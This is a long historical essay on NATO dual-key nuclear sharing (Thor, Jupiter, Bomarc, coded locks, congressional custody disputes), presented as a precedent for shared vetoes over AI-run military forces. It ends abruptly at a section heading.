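# Dual-key nuclear sharing as a precedent for jointly controlled automated forces

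## What a dual key does and what counts as an automated force

In nuclear sharing, a state stations some of its nuclear weapons with an ally and prepares the ally's forces to deliver them in war. The United States has done this with members of NATO since the 1950s. People often call this arrangement a "dual key", meaning that two separate authorities must each act before anyone can use the weapon. In a few cases there were two physical keys. More often, dual control depended on a promise, or on one side owning the bomb and the other owning the aircraft.

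At Kleine Brogel, an air base in Belgium, American forces hold the nuclear bombs and Belgian forces hold the aircraft that would carry them. Eleven of the base's aircraft shelters have a vault in the concrete floor, each with room for four bombs. In *Nuclear weapons sharing, 2023*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2023) estimated that the base held 10–15 American B61 bombs for Belgian F-16s, out of about 100 at six bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. Allies are bringing in a newer bomb, the B61-12, and the F-35A fighter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Like the F-16, the F-35A is a dual-capable aircraft, able to deliver conventional or nuclear weapons, and the division of labour has stayed the same.

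### From the vault to the target

While the bomb is in its vault, a US Air Force unit, the 701st Munitions Support Squadron, has custody of it. This means the squadron holds and guards the bomb but has no authority to use it. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official US Department of Defense handbook, defines custody as responsibility for controlling access to a weapon and its movement and transfer. According to an official directory quoted in TWZ's *Air Force Shows Off Squadron Logo Highlighting Stockpile Of Nuclear Bombs*, the squadron keeps the bombs until it receives "proper authority to release them" to the Belgian Air Force. NATO describes American control and custody of the bombs in Europe as "absolute".

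Under the procedure that NATO worked out during the Cold War, a request to use nuclear weapons would probably start with commanders at the front and go up to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe (SACEUR), who is NATO's senior operational commander and always a US officer. *No Annihilation Without Representation* (Michaels 2022) quotes a British document of 1983 on the next steps. The request would go to every member government and to the NATO council, and the governments' views would reach the nuclear powers if time permitted. The nuclear powers would then decide, and an ally's objection would not bind them.

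A 2022 NATO factsheet sets a stricter condition. A nuclear mission requires explicit approval from the Nuclear Planning Group, the NATO body for nuclear policy to which every ally except France belongs, and authorisation from the US president and the British prime minister. Majnemer, in *A Nuclear Veto?* (2025), reads this as a formal commitment to consensus and considers what allies could do if Washington went ahead without consensus. Those that host no weapons could do little. Some of them are supposed to support a nuclear mission with refuelling aircraft, reconnaissance and attacks on enemy air defences. They could withhold this support, but American forces can do the same jobs.

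Release, which comes next, is the owner's authorisation for a weapon to pass to the forces that will deliver it. Only the US president can give it, since a Department of Defense directive names the president as the sole authority for employing American nuclear weapons. Release is not necessarily an order to fire. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, distinguished the two for President Kennedy in 1962, and Michaels finds that it remained unclear whether SACEUR could use a released weapon as he saw fit.

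Someone must then enter a code to unlock the bomb. The lock, called a permissive action link, prevents arming without the right code, and the United States holds the codes. The US military's two-person rule requires at least two certified people to be present whenever anyone has access to the bomb, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised action. The warhead's electronics also prevent detonation until a person enters a distinctive signal of "intent", which designers may not store in the weapon. On a Belgian aircraft that person would presumably be the Belgian pilot, though the handbook describes the signal only in general terms.

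The last step is the flight. The United States trains allied pilots to deliver the B61, as the Federation of American Scientists' *New Nuclear Bomb Training At Dutch Air Base* describes for the Netherlands, but the pilots remain officers of their own air forces. The Belgian government, for example, can order its pilots to stay on the ground. This is a practical veto, the power to block use by withholding aircraft, crews, bases or airspace, whatever the agreements say. Majnemer points out that the United States might get round it. At some bases the aircraft are already American. At the others, Washington could decline to release the bombs to the host state, the ally on whose territory they sit, and send its own aircraft to use or remove them. To prevent that, the host would have to close its airspace or obstruct American troops on its soil, and it is unclear whether any host would be willing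 or able to do so.

The American veto is stronger than the Belgian one. The United States can block use through its custody of the weapons, a coded lock and the need for the president's signature, and Belgium has no ready way around these. Belgium can withhold its pilot, aircraft and runway, but the United States has substitutes for at least the first two.

### Control, decision and veto

Positive control is the ability to make a weapon work when the order comes. Negative control is the ability to prevent its use, and a veto is negative control in the hands of one party. In these terms Majnemer's finding is that the United States alone has positive control of its bombs in Europe, and that the dispute is over how much negative control the allies have. (American official documents use "positive control" more loosely, for keeping a weapon securely in hand.)

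In January 1963 Lester Pearson, then leader of the Canadian opposition, told the public that under a nuclear sharing agreement an American finger would be on the trigger and a Canadian one "on the safety catch". Two years later his own government agreed on procedures with the United States that let the commander of the joint North American air defence command bypass Canadian approval in an emergency, for instance if the Soviet Union attacked North America or a NATO ally.

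A joint decision is a promise by two governments to agree before use, with nothing physical to enforce it, whereas joint control gives each government a physical or technical means of blocking use. British ministers weighed the two in 1983, shortly before American cruise missiles were due in Britain. Hansard (1983) records that a defence minister told Parliament in March that the government was satisfied with "joint decision-making" and that the question of a dual key therefore did not arise. In May, Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, said that the existing understandings were effective and that nobody would launch a nuclear weapon from British territory without the prime minister's agreement (Hansard, 1983). Michaels shows that one private reason for turning down the second key was that asking for it would imply that Britain "had lost confidence" in the Americans. Joint control is awkward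 to request because a government has most use for a key when it distrusts its partner, and asking for one reveals that distrust.

A dual key requires two holders who answer to different authorities. The two-person rule also requires two people, but they can answer to the same authority. Both members of an American custodial team answer to the president, so the rule protects against a rogue team member but gives a host country such as Belgium no say in whether the weapons are used. A dual key is the smallest case of a k-of-n rule, under which any k of n key-holders can authorise an action.

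### The always/never problem

People who work on American nuclear weapons speak of the "always/never rule", under which a weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, treats this as a dilemma, because steps towards meeting one requirement usually make the other harder to meet. If a government lets officers in the field fire on their own judgement, it can answer an attack quickly, but more people can start a nuclear war. Requiring several layers of approval slows the response, and an enemy may hope to prevent it altogether by striking the leadership first.

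Warhead design involves the same trade-off. American designers include a component called a weaklink, which the bomb needs in order to detonate, and build it to fail early in a fire or a crash. Before the bomb receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. Before it receives the enabling signals, the chance must not exceed one in a million in an accident. But the weaklink is also one more part that has to work when the bomb is used. The handbook acknowledges that safety features trade off against performance, and not every American warhead has all of them.

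*When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (Feaver and Geers, 2017) adds a third demand, that civilians keep tighter control of nuclear weapons than of any others. The paper examines pre-delegation, in which a president authorises commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. President Eisenhower did so in 1957 for cases when there was no time to get his decision, and up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between his presidency and Gerald Ford's in the 1970s. Pre-delegation is hard to combine with coded locks, because it is meant for when nobody can reach the president, so the commander must already have everything that a valid order requires. Feaver and Geers observe that such a commander could also make an unauthorised order look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command.

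Another government's veto, like a heavy extra lock, makes a weapon harder to use. The more parties can block use, the less an adversary may believe that it will happen, which Majnemer calls the credibility–consensus trade-off. American officials wrote in a 1969 position paper, quoted by Michaels, that an enemy must not come to think that knocking out one channel of consultation would paralyse the decision. West German officials wanted a say over weapons fired from or onto German soil, but they also wanted a fast decision, since delay was likely to mean the destruction of the German interior. Hosts still have a reason to want a veto, because an adversary may retaliate against the base from which an attack came even if the local government opposed the attack.

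How much a second key weakens a threat's credibility depends on who holds it. If both governments would agree in every case that an adversary cares about, the key mostly adds delay and the risk that one of them cannot be reached. If they would often disagree, the key removes much of the threat, but it also does what its holder wanted it to do. No design avoids this problem, because a lock works the same way whether a refusal is wise or timid.

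### What counts as an automated force

An automated force is a military force in which AI mostly runs the weapons, planning or logistics, and few humans are in a position to refuse an order. A thousand drones that one officer can launch with a single command are an automated force, but a drone flown from a console is not, because its pilot can let go of the controls. An army that still has soldiers might also qualify if software plans its movements and supplies and nobody along the way can question the plan.

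People are an unwritten part of every arrangement described so far. The two-person rule works because a second technician can see that the first is doing something wrong. The Belgian veto works because Belgian pilots take their orders from Brussels. Governments have not always taken such obedience for granted. Michaels reports that in the late 1950s there was concern that European units might fire nuclear weapons on SACEUR's orders without first asking their own capitals. Soldiers may also have legal grounds for refusing. German military guidelines of 2008 forbade soldiers to take part in using nuclear weapons, even though German pilots were assigned that task. A 2018 revision reportedly dropped the rule, according to Kristensen and colleagues.

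Conventional armies contain thousands of people who can obstruct an order. An order to attack a neighbouring country or fire on a crowd passes through staff officers, drivers, armourers and radio operators, any of whom can refuse it, delay it or tell a reporter. None has a formal veto, but together they can make some orders very hard to carry out. Software that executes every properly authenticated command would remove that resistance. It would also remove human soldiers' panic, mistakes and disobedience to lawful orders, which is part of its appeal.

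Nuclear weapons long ago gave a handful of people the power to do enormous damage. Governments could not rely on the slowness of a large organisation as a check, so they built codes, locks and two-person procedures. Automating conventional forces would create a similar situation by putting a great deal of violence at the command of very few people, which is the reason to look to nuclear sharing for a model. This comparison is an inference from how the two kinds of force work and is not made in the nuclear literature.

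The comparison is limited because an automated force would act all the time, mostly in small ways. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and a veto over so rare an act is at least conceivable. Feaver and Geers similarly think that the always/never dilemma does not apply to cyber operations in quite its nuclear form, partly because attacks on networks are almost constant. Two governments could hardly approve each shot of a drone swarm, but they could agree on a standing authorisation, meaning permission given in advance for a class of actions within set limits of time, place and target. Eisenhower's instructions of 1957 were of this type, and they have the same weakness, which is that giving permission in advance gives up the veto over individual acts. Arceneaux argues that every nuclear state must eventually delegate the ability to use its weapons, and that the useful question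 is when to do so, which would also arise for software.

### Two versions of the proposal

Two or more allied states could each hold a key that can block an automated force, so that none of them could send it to war alone. Allies would want this to stay out of wars they had not chosen. The keys could also be divided among branches of a single government, so that the head of government could not set the force in motion without something held by another branch, such as a legislature or a court. Legislators and judges would want a key to stop a leader from turning the force on the country itself, the danger that Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups.

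Nuclear practice offers more precedent for joint control between allies than for joint control within one government. In the United States, only the executive branch holds a nuclear key. The Departments of Defense and Energy share responsibility for the safety and security of the weapons, but both answer to the president. Russian procedures, as Arceneaux describes them, require the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff to act together, but the president appoints the other two.

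Few authors have applied nuclear sharing directly to forces that AI runs. Feaver and Geers come fairly close, but they apply the nuclear experience to cyber conflict and focus on advance permission rather than shared vetoes. Most of the case therefore has to rest on the nuclear record, allies' disputes over conventional weapons and newer work on military AI, and on inferences that connect them. At Kleine Brogel, control depends less on the agreements than on who has the bomb, who has the code and who has the pilot. For an automated force, the question is whether a second government, or a second branch of the same one, can hold something that the force needs to fight and that the first holder cannot replace or work around.

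## 1950–1963: Promises of joint decision and the first missiles with two keys

For a few years Britain had, on paper, a veto over the use of every American atomic bomb. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 set terms for British and American wartime work on the bomb, and in it the two governments promised not to use the weapon against third parties "without each other's consent". Britain consented to its use against Japan on 1 July 1945, according to a British Academy chronology. *No Annihilation Without Representation* notes that it is debatable whether a refusal would have stopped the attack. Britain had no physical control over the bombs or the aircraft, so a refusal would have worked only if Washington had kept its word.

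American officials soon wanted to get rid of the clause. Robert Lovett, a senior figure in the Truman administration, said one of the main reasons for a later atomic agreement with Britain was "to kill the Quebec agreement" (quoted in Jones 2011). In *Great Britain, the United States, and Consultation*, Jones describes how British governments then pressed for a formal promise of consultation before any use of the bomb, while the Americans insisted on keeping that decision to themselves.

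Britain obtained a narrower commitment in October 1951, when the two governments agreed to decide jointly on any emergency use of British airfields hosting American bombers, "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time". Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, told Parliament that this understanding "depended upon no formal document" (Hansard, 1957), and later that it was not limited to nuclear weapons (Hansard, 1960). The British veto now applied to the bases rather than the weapons, so a bomber taking off from Nebraska did not need British agreement. President Eisenhower had an exception in mind even for the bases, saying that after a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor, "We should then have to act at once".

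### What the Murphy–Dean agreement required

In June 1958 Robert Murphy of the State Department and the British diplomat Patrick Dean wrote down how the two governments would reach a joint decision. Their *Report to the President and the Prime Minister* (United States and United Kingdom Governments, 1958) required the two leaders to speak personally. It covered American strategic bombers based in Britain, British bombers carrying American nuclear weapons, and the Thor missiles Britain was about to receive. Britain therefore needed American agreement to send some of its own aircraft. Jones (2024) argues in *A matter of joint decision* that the agreement reveals a good deal about how independent the British deterrent was. Later presidents and prime ministers updated and reaffirmed the agreement.

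The agreement did not cover American forces outside Britain, and the United States kept the right to withdraw its bombers and base them elsewhere. If Britain refused, a president could in principle have moved the aircraft and attacked from another country. Time was also short. If an attack was already under way, the head of the US Strategic Air Command could send his alert bombers towards their targets at once, although they could not pass a set line without further orders. *Aide Memoire* (British Embassy, Washington, 1958) describes a similar British plan, in which aircraft would already be flying towards a "stop line" while officials arranged for the prime minister to talk to the president.

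No lock or key enforced the promise of joint decision. If the two leaders could not talk, it depended on American officers. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* required a commander retaliating after a nuclear attack on the United States to comply with "applicable international agreements or understandings, if any" when firing from friendly foreign territory. He might well have complied, but no British official could have made him do so.

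### American warheads for allied forces

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, showing that it was close to having missiles that could reach the United States. In December NATO's heads of government agreed to stockpile American nuclear warheads in Europe for allied forces to deliver in war, and to deploy intermediate-range missiles there. In *Message by President Eisenhower on Atomic Cooperation with NATO Countries*, Eisenhower (1959) told Congress that the decision was a response to the Soviet armed forces receiving the most modern weapons.

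Each host then negotiated its own terms. *Transmitting Documents Constituting Military Atomic Stockpile and "Consent" Agreements* (American Embassy, Rome, 1962) contains the terms for Italy. American personnel had custody of the weapons and maintained and assembled them. Italian forces guarded the outside of the storage sites and transported the weapons within the country. After release, the forces would use the weapons under SACEUR's procedures.

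Most allies did not want the missiles. They feared provoking the Soviet Union and, in many cases, their own voters, and only Italy and Turkey accepted (Bernstein 1980, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*). Italian leaders mainly wanted status. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, finds that they saw American weapons on Italian soil as a way to become equal to the larger European powers. A veto mattered to them partly as a sign of that equality.

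### How the Thor keys worked

Britain had made its own missile arrangement before the NATO decision. Eisenhower and Macmillan agreed in March 1957 that the United States would supply Thor, a missile with a range of 1,500 miles and a 1.44-megaton warhead. The Labour opposition complained that the government knew too little about American nuclear operations in Britain and had too little control over them. British negotiators therefore asked for wording that "would at least appear to give the UK some physical control", according to American records cited in *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000). A January 1958 draft set out a two-key system, and the agreement the governments signed in February required them to decide jointly on any launch.

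By April 1960 there were 60 Thors at four main bases in eastern England and their satellite stations. When a peer cited Thor in 1983 as a model for cruise missiles, the government replied that Britain had owned and manned the system and paid for nearly all of it (Hansard (1983)). The United States owned the warheads, and its officers had custody of them. Launch orders would come through two separate channels, one from the Strategic Air Command and the other from the Air Ministry through the RAF's Bomber Command.

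A former RAF launch officer described the launch procedure to Twigge and Scott in five phases. In the first, the crew checked the equipment and target data and started the countdown. In the second, they drew back the shelter and raised the missile, and in the third they loaded the fuel. In the fourth, they switched the missile to its own power supply and topped up the liquid oxygen if necessary. In the fifth, the authenticated codes arrived, an RAF officer and an American officer turned their keys, and the engine started. The British key launched the missile and the American key armed the warhead, so either government could prevent a nuclear strike by withholding its key.

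The launch sequence took about 15 minutes. The crew could pause it eight minutes before launch, with the missile upright but empty, or two minutes before launch, with the fuel on board. They could hold the second position for only two hours before the liquid oxygen froze some of the components, and the missile then needed six hours to recover.

Such speed was possible only if the warhead was already on the missile. The first plan had been to store the warheads separately, which would have given the Americans a second barrier. But making Thor ready would then have taken 24 hours with the warheads at the main bases, and 57 hours with them at the American base at Lakenheath. British intelligence expected no more than 24 hours' warning of a heavy Soviet attack. In May 1960 it was decided to fit the warheads permanently. A letter that month to Christian Herter, the American secretary of state,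 objected that American custody now meant only holding one firing key, and that by the same reasoning the British could claim exclusive custody too.

### What the keys did not prevent

In 1960 an RAF officer accidentally armed a Thor by leaning on the American keyway. The manufacturer and the US Air Force then fixed the fault in all the missiles. Another launch officer recalled that finding ways around the two keys was "a game we all played", apparently with good intentions. Thor never received the coded locks that the United States adopted after members of Congress complained about weak custody in Europe.

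Both governments held a key to Thor, but nearly all the people at the launch site were British, so the British had more opportunity to bypass the other side's key. Twigge and Scott consider it "perhaps not impossible" that a British crew could have armed a missile without American consent. They find it almost inconceivable that the Americans could have overridden the British, because only one American took part in a launch. At Kleine Brogel today, by contrast, the American veto is the stronger one.

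The keys also restricted nothing short of a launch. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Air Marshal Sir Kenneth Cross, brought 59 of the 60 Thors to 15 minutes' readiness. He apparently did not consult the Americans, although their officers on site would have noticed. Neither government needed the other's key to order such an alert, though an adversary might have taken it as preparation for an attack.

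Britain's veto over the missiles on its soil did not give it a say in how the United States handled the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy promised to speak to Macmillan before taking drastic action over Cuba, but the head of the Foreign Office, Sir Harold Caccia, warned that this "does not mean that we shall be consulted". Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors under United Nations supervision if that would help Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to back down, but Kennedy was not interested. The United States could have started a war over Cuba without using any weapons based in Britain, and Soviet retaliation might still have fallen on British bases.

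### The Jupiters and the missile crisis

The Jupiter was a similar liquid-fuelled missile. Italy took 30 and Turkey 15. As with Thor, the host owned the missiles, and the United States owned and had custody of the warheads. In Italy, Italian crews operated the missiles while Americans controlled the arming of the warheads. In Turkey, soldiers of both nations manned the sites. SACEUR would give the order to launch, but only with the consent of the United States and the host. According to *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, a history of the programme, each squadron had to be able to fire all 15 of its missiles within 15 minutes of an order. Bernstein writes that the Jupiters took hours to fire, which may be closer to the time needed from a lower state of readiness.

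The Italian public heard little of this. In a parliamentary debate in April 1959, the government said that the installations would be under exclusive national control and that nobody could use them without Italy's consent. The installations were Italian, although the warheads were not. The government refused to give the Senate the text of the agreement and, according to De Andreis in *The Nuclear Debate in Italy*, did not reveal that there was a dual key.

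Bernstein calls the Turkish arrangement a dual veto "in principle" and doubts that it would have survived a crisis. Turkish troops might have seized the warheads, for example, and the few Americans at the sites might not have been able to stop them. Kennedy feared that if the United States attacked Cuba, the Soviet Union might strike the Jupiter sites in reprisal, and the American officers there might take the strike for the start of a general war and fire the missiles.

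On 22 October 1962 Kennedy asked Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, whether new orders had gone out to the Jupiter missile sites. Nitze replied that the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected because standing instructions already forbade firing without the president's order. He said they also believed that a Soviet nuclear attack on NATO would require immediately carrying out a plan that, in his words, "is nuclear war". Kennedy insisted. Within an hour, according to History News Network's *The President Makes Certain that His Orders Have Been Carried Out*, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told NATO's commander to make certain that nobody fired a Jupiter without specific presidential authorisation. If anyone tried, the American custodians were to "destroy or make inoperable" the weapons.

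The order suggests that Kennedy did not think the American key was enough. Withholding the key would not stop someone who had found a way to bypass it, but soldiers standing next to the missile with orders to wreck it might. Bernstein notes that a sniper's bullet could puncture the Jupiter's thin skin and disable it, so the custodians would not have needed much equipment.

### Why the Jupiters left

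The Jupiters' vulnerability was also a reason to remove them. They stood in the open, within reach of Soviet missiles, and would probably have been among the first targets in a war. This made them most useful for a first strike, and Kennedy's advisers thought them provocative. In October 1962, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, secretly told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone in "four or five months" if the Soviet Union withdrew its own from Cuba. Washington also withdrew the missiles in Italy, to make the Turkish withdrawal less conspicuous.

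Turkey did not know of the bargain. National Security Archive (2023) documents show that American officials presented the withdrawal as modernisation, in which Polaris submarines in the Mediterranean would take over the missiles' role. Turkish ministers asked about joint control of the new weapon and wanted Turkish personnel on the submarines. Washington refused, but it let Turkish and Italian officers at SACEUR's headquarters help choose targets. The Turkish military, which had the final say in Ankara, did not agree until the United States offered more military aid. The last Jupiter in Turkey was taken down on 24 April 1963.

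Turkey's key let it block a launch but gave it no part in the decision to trade the missiles away. Its cooperation in dismantling them had some value, and it was able to bargain over compensation. But it gave up missiles whose launch it could physically block in exchange for a submarine over which it had no such control. Britain gave up Thor in the same year because ministers had decided in July 1962 that the missile was expensive and could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon, meaning one able to survive an attack and hit back.

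### Consent without a key in Italy

Besides the Jupiters, the American arsenal in Italy included short-range rockets and bombs for aircraft. In 1961 the Italian government asked for the same right over these weapons that it had over the Jupiters. In a July telegram to the Rome embassy, the Department of State (1961) gave two reasons for resisting. Other allies might ask for the same treatment, and written understandings on use could lead to requests for "physical operational control procedures" to make them effective, which might slow NATO's forces in an emergency. American officials thus understood that a right to consent was separate from a means of withholding consent.

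The American ambassador in Rome disagreed with his superiors. In a September cable to the Department of State (1961), he pointed out that Italy had been remarkably accommodating. It had allowed American nuclear weapons at the Aviano air base without giving even informal approval, and it had never asked how many there were. He and General Lauris Norstad, then SACEUR, thought that Washington could not legitimately deny the request, though Norstad would have preferred to promise "consultation" rather than "agreement". The ambassador also warned that an uneasy Italy could limit how many weapons entered the country by restricting storage space.

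Italy obtained a stronger commitment in an exchange of notes on 13 January 1962, which provided that the decision to use American nuclear weapons located in Italy would be taken "only in agreement with" the two governments. The wording closely followed the Thor agreement, including the references to circumstances at the time and to the duty under the North Atlantic Treaty to treat an attack on one ally as an attack on all. But the notes did not provide for a lock, an Italian officer at the storage site or any other way to enforce the rule, and the Jupiters remained the only weapons in Italy with physical keys.

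Italy's practical control over a weapon therefore depended on who would deliver it, although the agreement gave Italy the same legal right either way. Rome could order Italian crews not to fire a launcher they operated, but where American forces had both the warhead and the launcher, as at Aviano, it had only the written promise.

### Canada's exceptions

Canada's case was harder because its weapons were for air defence. The Bomarc was a nuclear-armed missile for shooting down Soviet bombers, and the dispute over accepting warheads for it split John Diefenbaker's cabinet. His successor, Lester Pearson, reached an agreement with the United States and presented it to the House of Commons in September 1963, according to the Diefenbaker Canada Centre's *The Nuclear Question in Canada*. The agreement required both governments to authorise use of the warheads. *Secrets of the BOMARC* (2014) describes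 how US custodians held the key to each launcher's access door and Canadians could not enter the building where the Americans maintained the warheads. Canada relied on its air force crews to refuse a launch.

The emergency bypass of 1965 favoured the American commander of NORAD, the joint air defence command, and further weakened the Canadian veto. *No Annihilation Without Representation* shows that Canadian officials had already been willing in the early 1950s to let the United States act without consultation if the Soviet Union attacked North America or another NATO member. They had been much more reluctant to allow this for attacks on American forces elsewhere, since a war in Asia might then have drawn Canada in. British ministers took a different position in public. When an MP asked in February 1958 about an agreement that gave Britain's consent in advance, the defence minister replied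 that there was "no such agreement" (Hansard (1958)).

The Canadian military objected to a dual key on practical grounds, arguing that it suited offensive weapons better than air defence. A government has good reason to hesitate before destroying a foreign city, but if it hesitates over shooting down a bomber, the bomber may get through. The air defence weapon would also go off over or near the defender's own territory. Whether a weapon is offensive matters less than whether it is still useful after a delay. Thor was offensive, yet it too had to launch within minutes or risk being destroyed on the ground. Bomarc would not have been useful after a delay, so Canada agreed in advance to its use in the most urgent cases, keeping its crews at the launchers but giving up its right to be asked.

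## 1959–1964: Weak custody and the introduction of coded locks

In January 1960 General Norstad, as SACEUR, decided to put NATO's nuclear strike forces on quick reaction alert. Allied air forces that he considered capable would keep two aircraft in each squadron ready to take off within 15 minutes, with complete American bombs already attached. Unlike the Thor and Jupiter missiles, the alert aircraft had no second key, only an American guard stationed near the aircraft and its allied pilot.

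Officially the bombs were still in American custody. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), 1978) says that American troops had to control access to a weapon so closely that taking it without permission would require "an act of force". With most weapons the custodian went further and held back a part. For the Honest John, a short-range rocket, he kept the arming plug, without which nobody could detonate the warhead. Nike Hercules, an air defence missile, had to stand ready on its launcher, so he kept its arming plug and motor igniters and also controlled the firing console. The bombs on the alert aircraft were already complete, so the custodian had no part to hold back.

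### What the law allowed

The Atomic Energy Act prohibited anyone else, including foreign governments, from possessing an American nuclear weapon. In 1958 Congress loosened the Act to let allies have more design information and some non-nuclear parts. Defense Department officials assured Congress at the time that the nuclear components would stay separate from the aircraft or missile meant to carry them. Loading complete weapons onto alert aircraft plainly broke that assurance. Whether it also broke the law was disputed for most of 1960.

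Senator Clinton Anderson chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear matters for Congress. He thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft made custody joint, and that this would be legal only if the law changed. Representative Chet Holifield, who also led the committee at times, was more lenient about parked aircraft. He said a soldier beside one was almost as good as a soldier guarding a storage bunker. But "after the wheels are up," he said, the United States no longer had possession, and the president could not constitutionally allow that before hostilities began.

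Holifield had in mind a 1959 letter in which the Department of Defense proposed that the RAF defend Britain with American nuclear weapons under "control without physical custody". British crews could then fire the weapons without a formal transfer of ownership. The committee had the project delayed, and its money ran out in the summer of 1960.

The Defense and State Departments maintained that the existing arrangements were lawful. Their standard was the easiest to meet because the custody rule set no minimum for the force needed to steal a weapon. A single teenage guard with a rifle satisfied the rule, since anyone who wanted the bomb would have to get past him.

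### The inspection of 1960

Since 1954 the law had required the Defense Department to keep the Joint Committee fully and currently informed about its nuclear activities, and since 1958 Congress had been able to veto any new agreement on military nuclear cooperation within 60 days. Ramey, the committee's staff director, complained in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the department reported only what it considered significant, and only after it had made up its mind. The committee had to ask before anyone officially told it about the two keys on Thor and Jupiter. Newspapers printed photographs of the Thor keys from a press tour while the system was still classified secret. Ramey thought the keys gave the United States joint possession at most.

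The State Department, which negotiated the agreements for stationing the weapons, did not know much more. It admitted in a February 1961 paper that the agreements made the Americans responsible for custody without defining how they would exercise it. The Pentagon did not send the department the detailed arrangements until 30 January 1961. In the summer of 1960 the department had sent an official to look at typical sites, but he got only as far as Paris because Norstad objected to a purely American inspection of NATO bases.

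In November and December 1960 Holifield led a congressional subcommittee around 15 nuclear sites in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went as a consultant and described the trip 45 years later to the Nevada Test Site Oral History Project. He remembered groups of four allied aircraft, Belgian and German, waiting on the runway with American bombs under them. The guard was one American soldier of 18 or 19 with a rifle. Agnew asked him what he would do if the four pilots came out, got into their aircraft and started to do something. Agnew thought the arrangement was obviously ridiculous.

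In a better-known version, from a published account quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Greetings from Los Alamos*, the sentry replied that he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb. A bullet would more likely have ruined the bomb than set off a nuclear explosion. The account itself says its details are hazy and does not establish whether the aircraft was German or Turkish, and Agnew was vague about the year.

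Records from the time support the substance of the story. The National Security Archive has published the transcript of a closed session in September 1962 in which Holifield told General Lyman Lemnitzer, the outgoing chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, what the inspectors had concluded. He said the United States had technical custody, as the law required, but in practice had handed the weapons over and kept "just a token custody". Holifield worried less about a reckless pilot than about an unstable government, Communist infiltration or what he called a "Colonel's Revolt". The inspectors had also found a base that relied on commercial telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris, so a guard who saw something wrong might have had trouble reporting it.

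The subcommittee's report reached the new Kennedy administration early in 1961. In it, the subcommittee accused the Defense and State Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act, and of settling the most important questions in secret agreements that Congress never saw. It argued that if the executive wanted to give allies some joint possession of the weapons, it should say so and ask Congress to change the law after hearings and debate. The subcommittee also recommended fitting a permissive action link to every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy himself wondered whether control of the weapons assigned to allies "actually conformed to law".

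### What a lock could and could not fix

The lock was Agnew's idea. He took it to Don Cotter, an engineer at the Sandia laboratory who had run the project for the Mark 7, the bomb Agnew had seen on the runways. Cotter's colleagues built a rough model, which Agnew and Cotter demonstrated to the Joint Committee. The model did not work, and a green light came on where Agnew had planned to point out a red one. He changed his commentary to match the lights, and by his account the committee never knew the model had failed.

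Military officers strongly opposed the locks. Agnew recalled them complaining that a lock implied distrust of them and that the code might not arrive. He replied to the second complaint that they were not supposed to act without an order anyway, so waiting for a code was no different from waiting for an order. This is a good reply when officers can receive orders. It is weaker for an officer who has lost contact but has advance permission to fire, because he needs no further order but would still need the code.

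Lemnitzer made the military case to the committee in those terms. He said that communications would be tenuous in a nuclear war, and that American troops might find their weapons inoperative because an explosion had destroyed a headquarters. Faced again with the always/never dilemma, the Joint Chiefs preferred "always". They argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness, and they considered the weapons in Europe safe enough for their purpose.

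At least one general, John D. Stevenson, who commanded tactical air forces, thought the Chiefs were wrong. He told Agnew that the lock would let him spread his weapons out without worrying about who might use them. Without it he had to keep them together under guard, where a single attack could presumably destroy many of them. The Chiefs were right that a lock can only make an individual bomb harder to use, but Stevenson was thinking of the whole force, which might be readier for war if its commander could safely disperse it.

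Officials also disagreed about the danger itself. A task force under General Partridge reported in 1961 that the safeguards on weapons under American control were adequate, though it recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allies. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the group had not concentrated on the security of the weapons and that the Pentagon should look further.

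Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, gave the clearest account of what a lock could achieve, in a memorandum of 29 May 1962 that accompanies the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). He listed four possible aims, in order of technical difficulty:

- stopping a single deranged person
- meeting the legal and political requirements of American control
- preventing unauthorised use by American or allied troops during a crisis or in combat
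- making a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it

Existing precautions gave some protection against a deranged individual, and Wiesner thought the new locks would probably make that protection decisive. They would also "certainly deter" unauthorised use by the troops who had the weapons, but they could not fully protect a captured weapon. That would take further development, perhaps of a weapon that destroyed itself when anyone tried to bypass the lock. Wiesner left the legal question out of his review.

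The lock was weakest against Holifield's colonels, who had been one of the reasons for proposing it. Its protection depended on how long they held a bomb. The lock would stop a mutinous squadron from using its bombs that night, but a government that kept a seized bomb for months, with engineers to work on it, might get past the lock or at least recover the nuclear material. Agnew said in 2005 that people who could "fool around" with a weapon for long enough could bypass the device.

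### The halt and Kennedy's order

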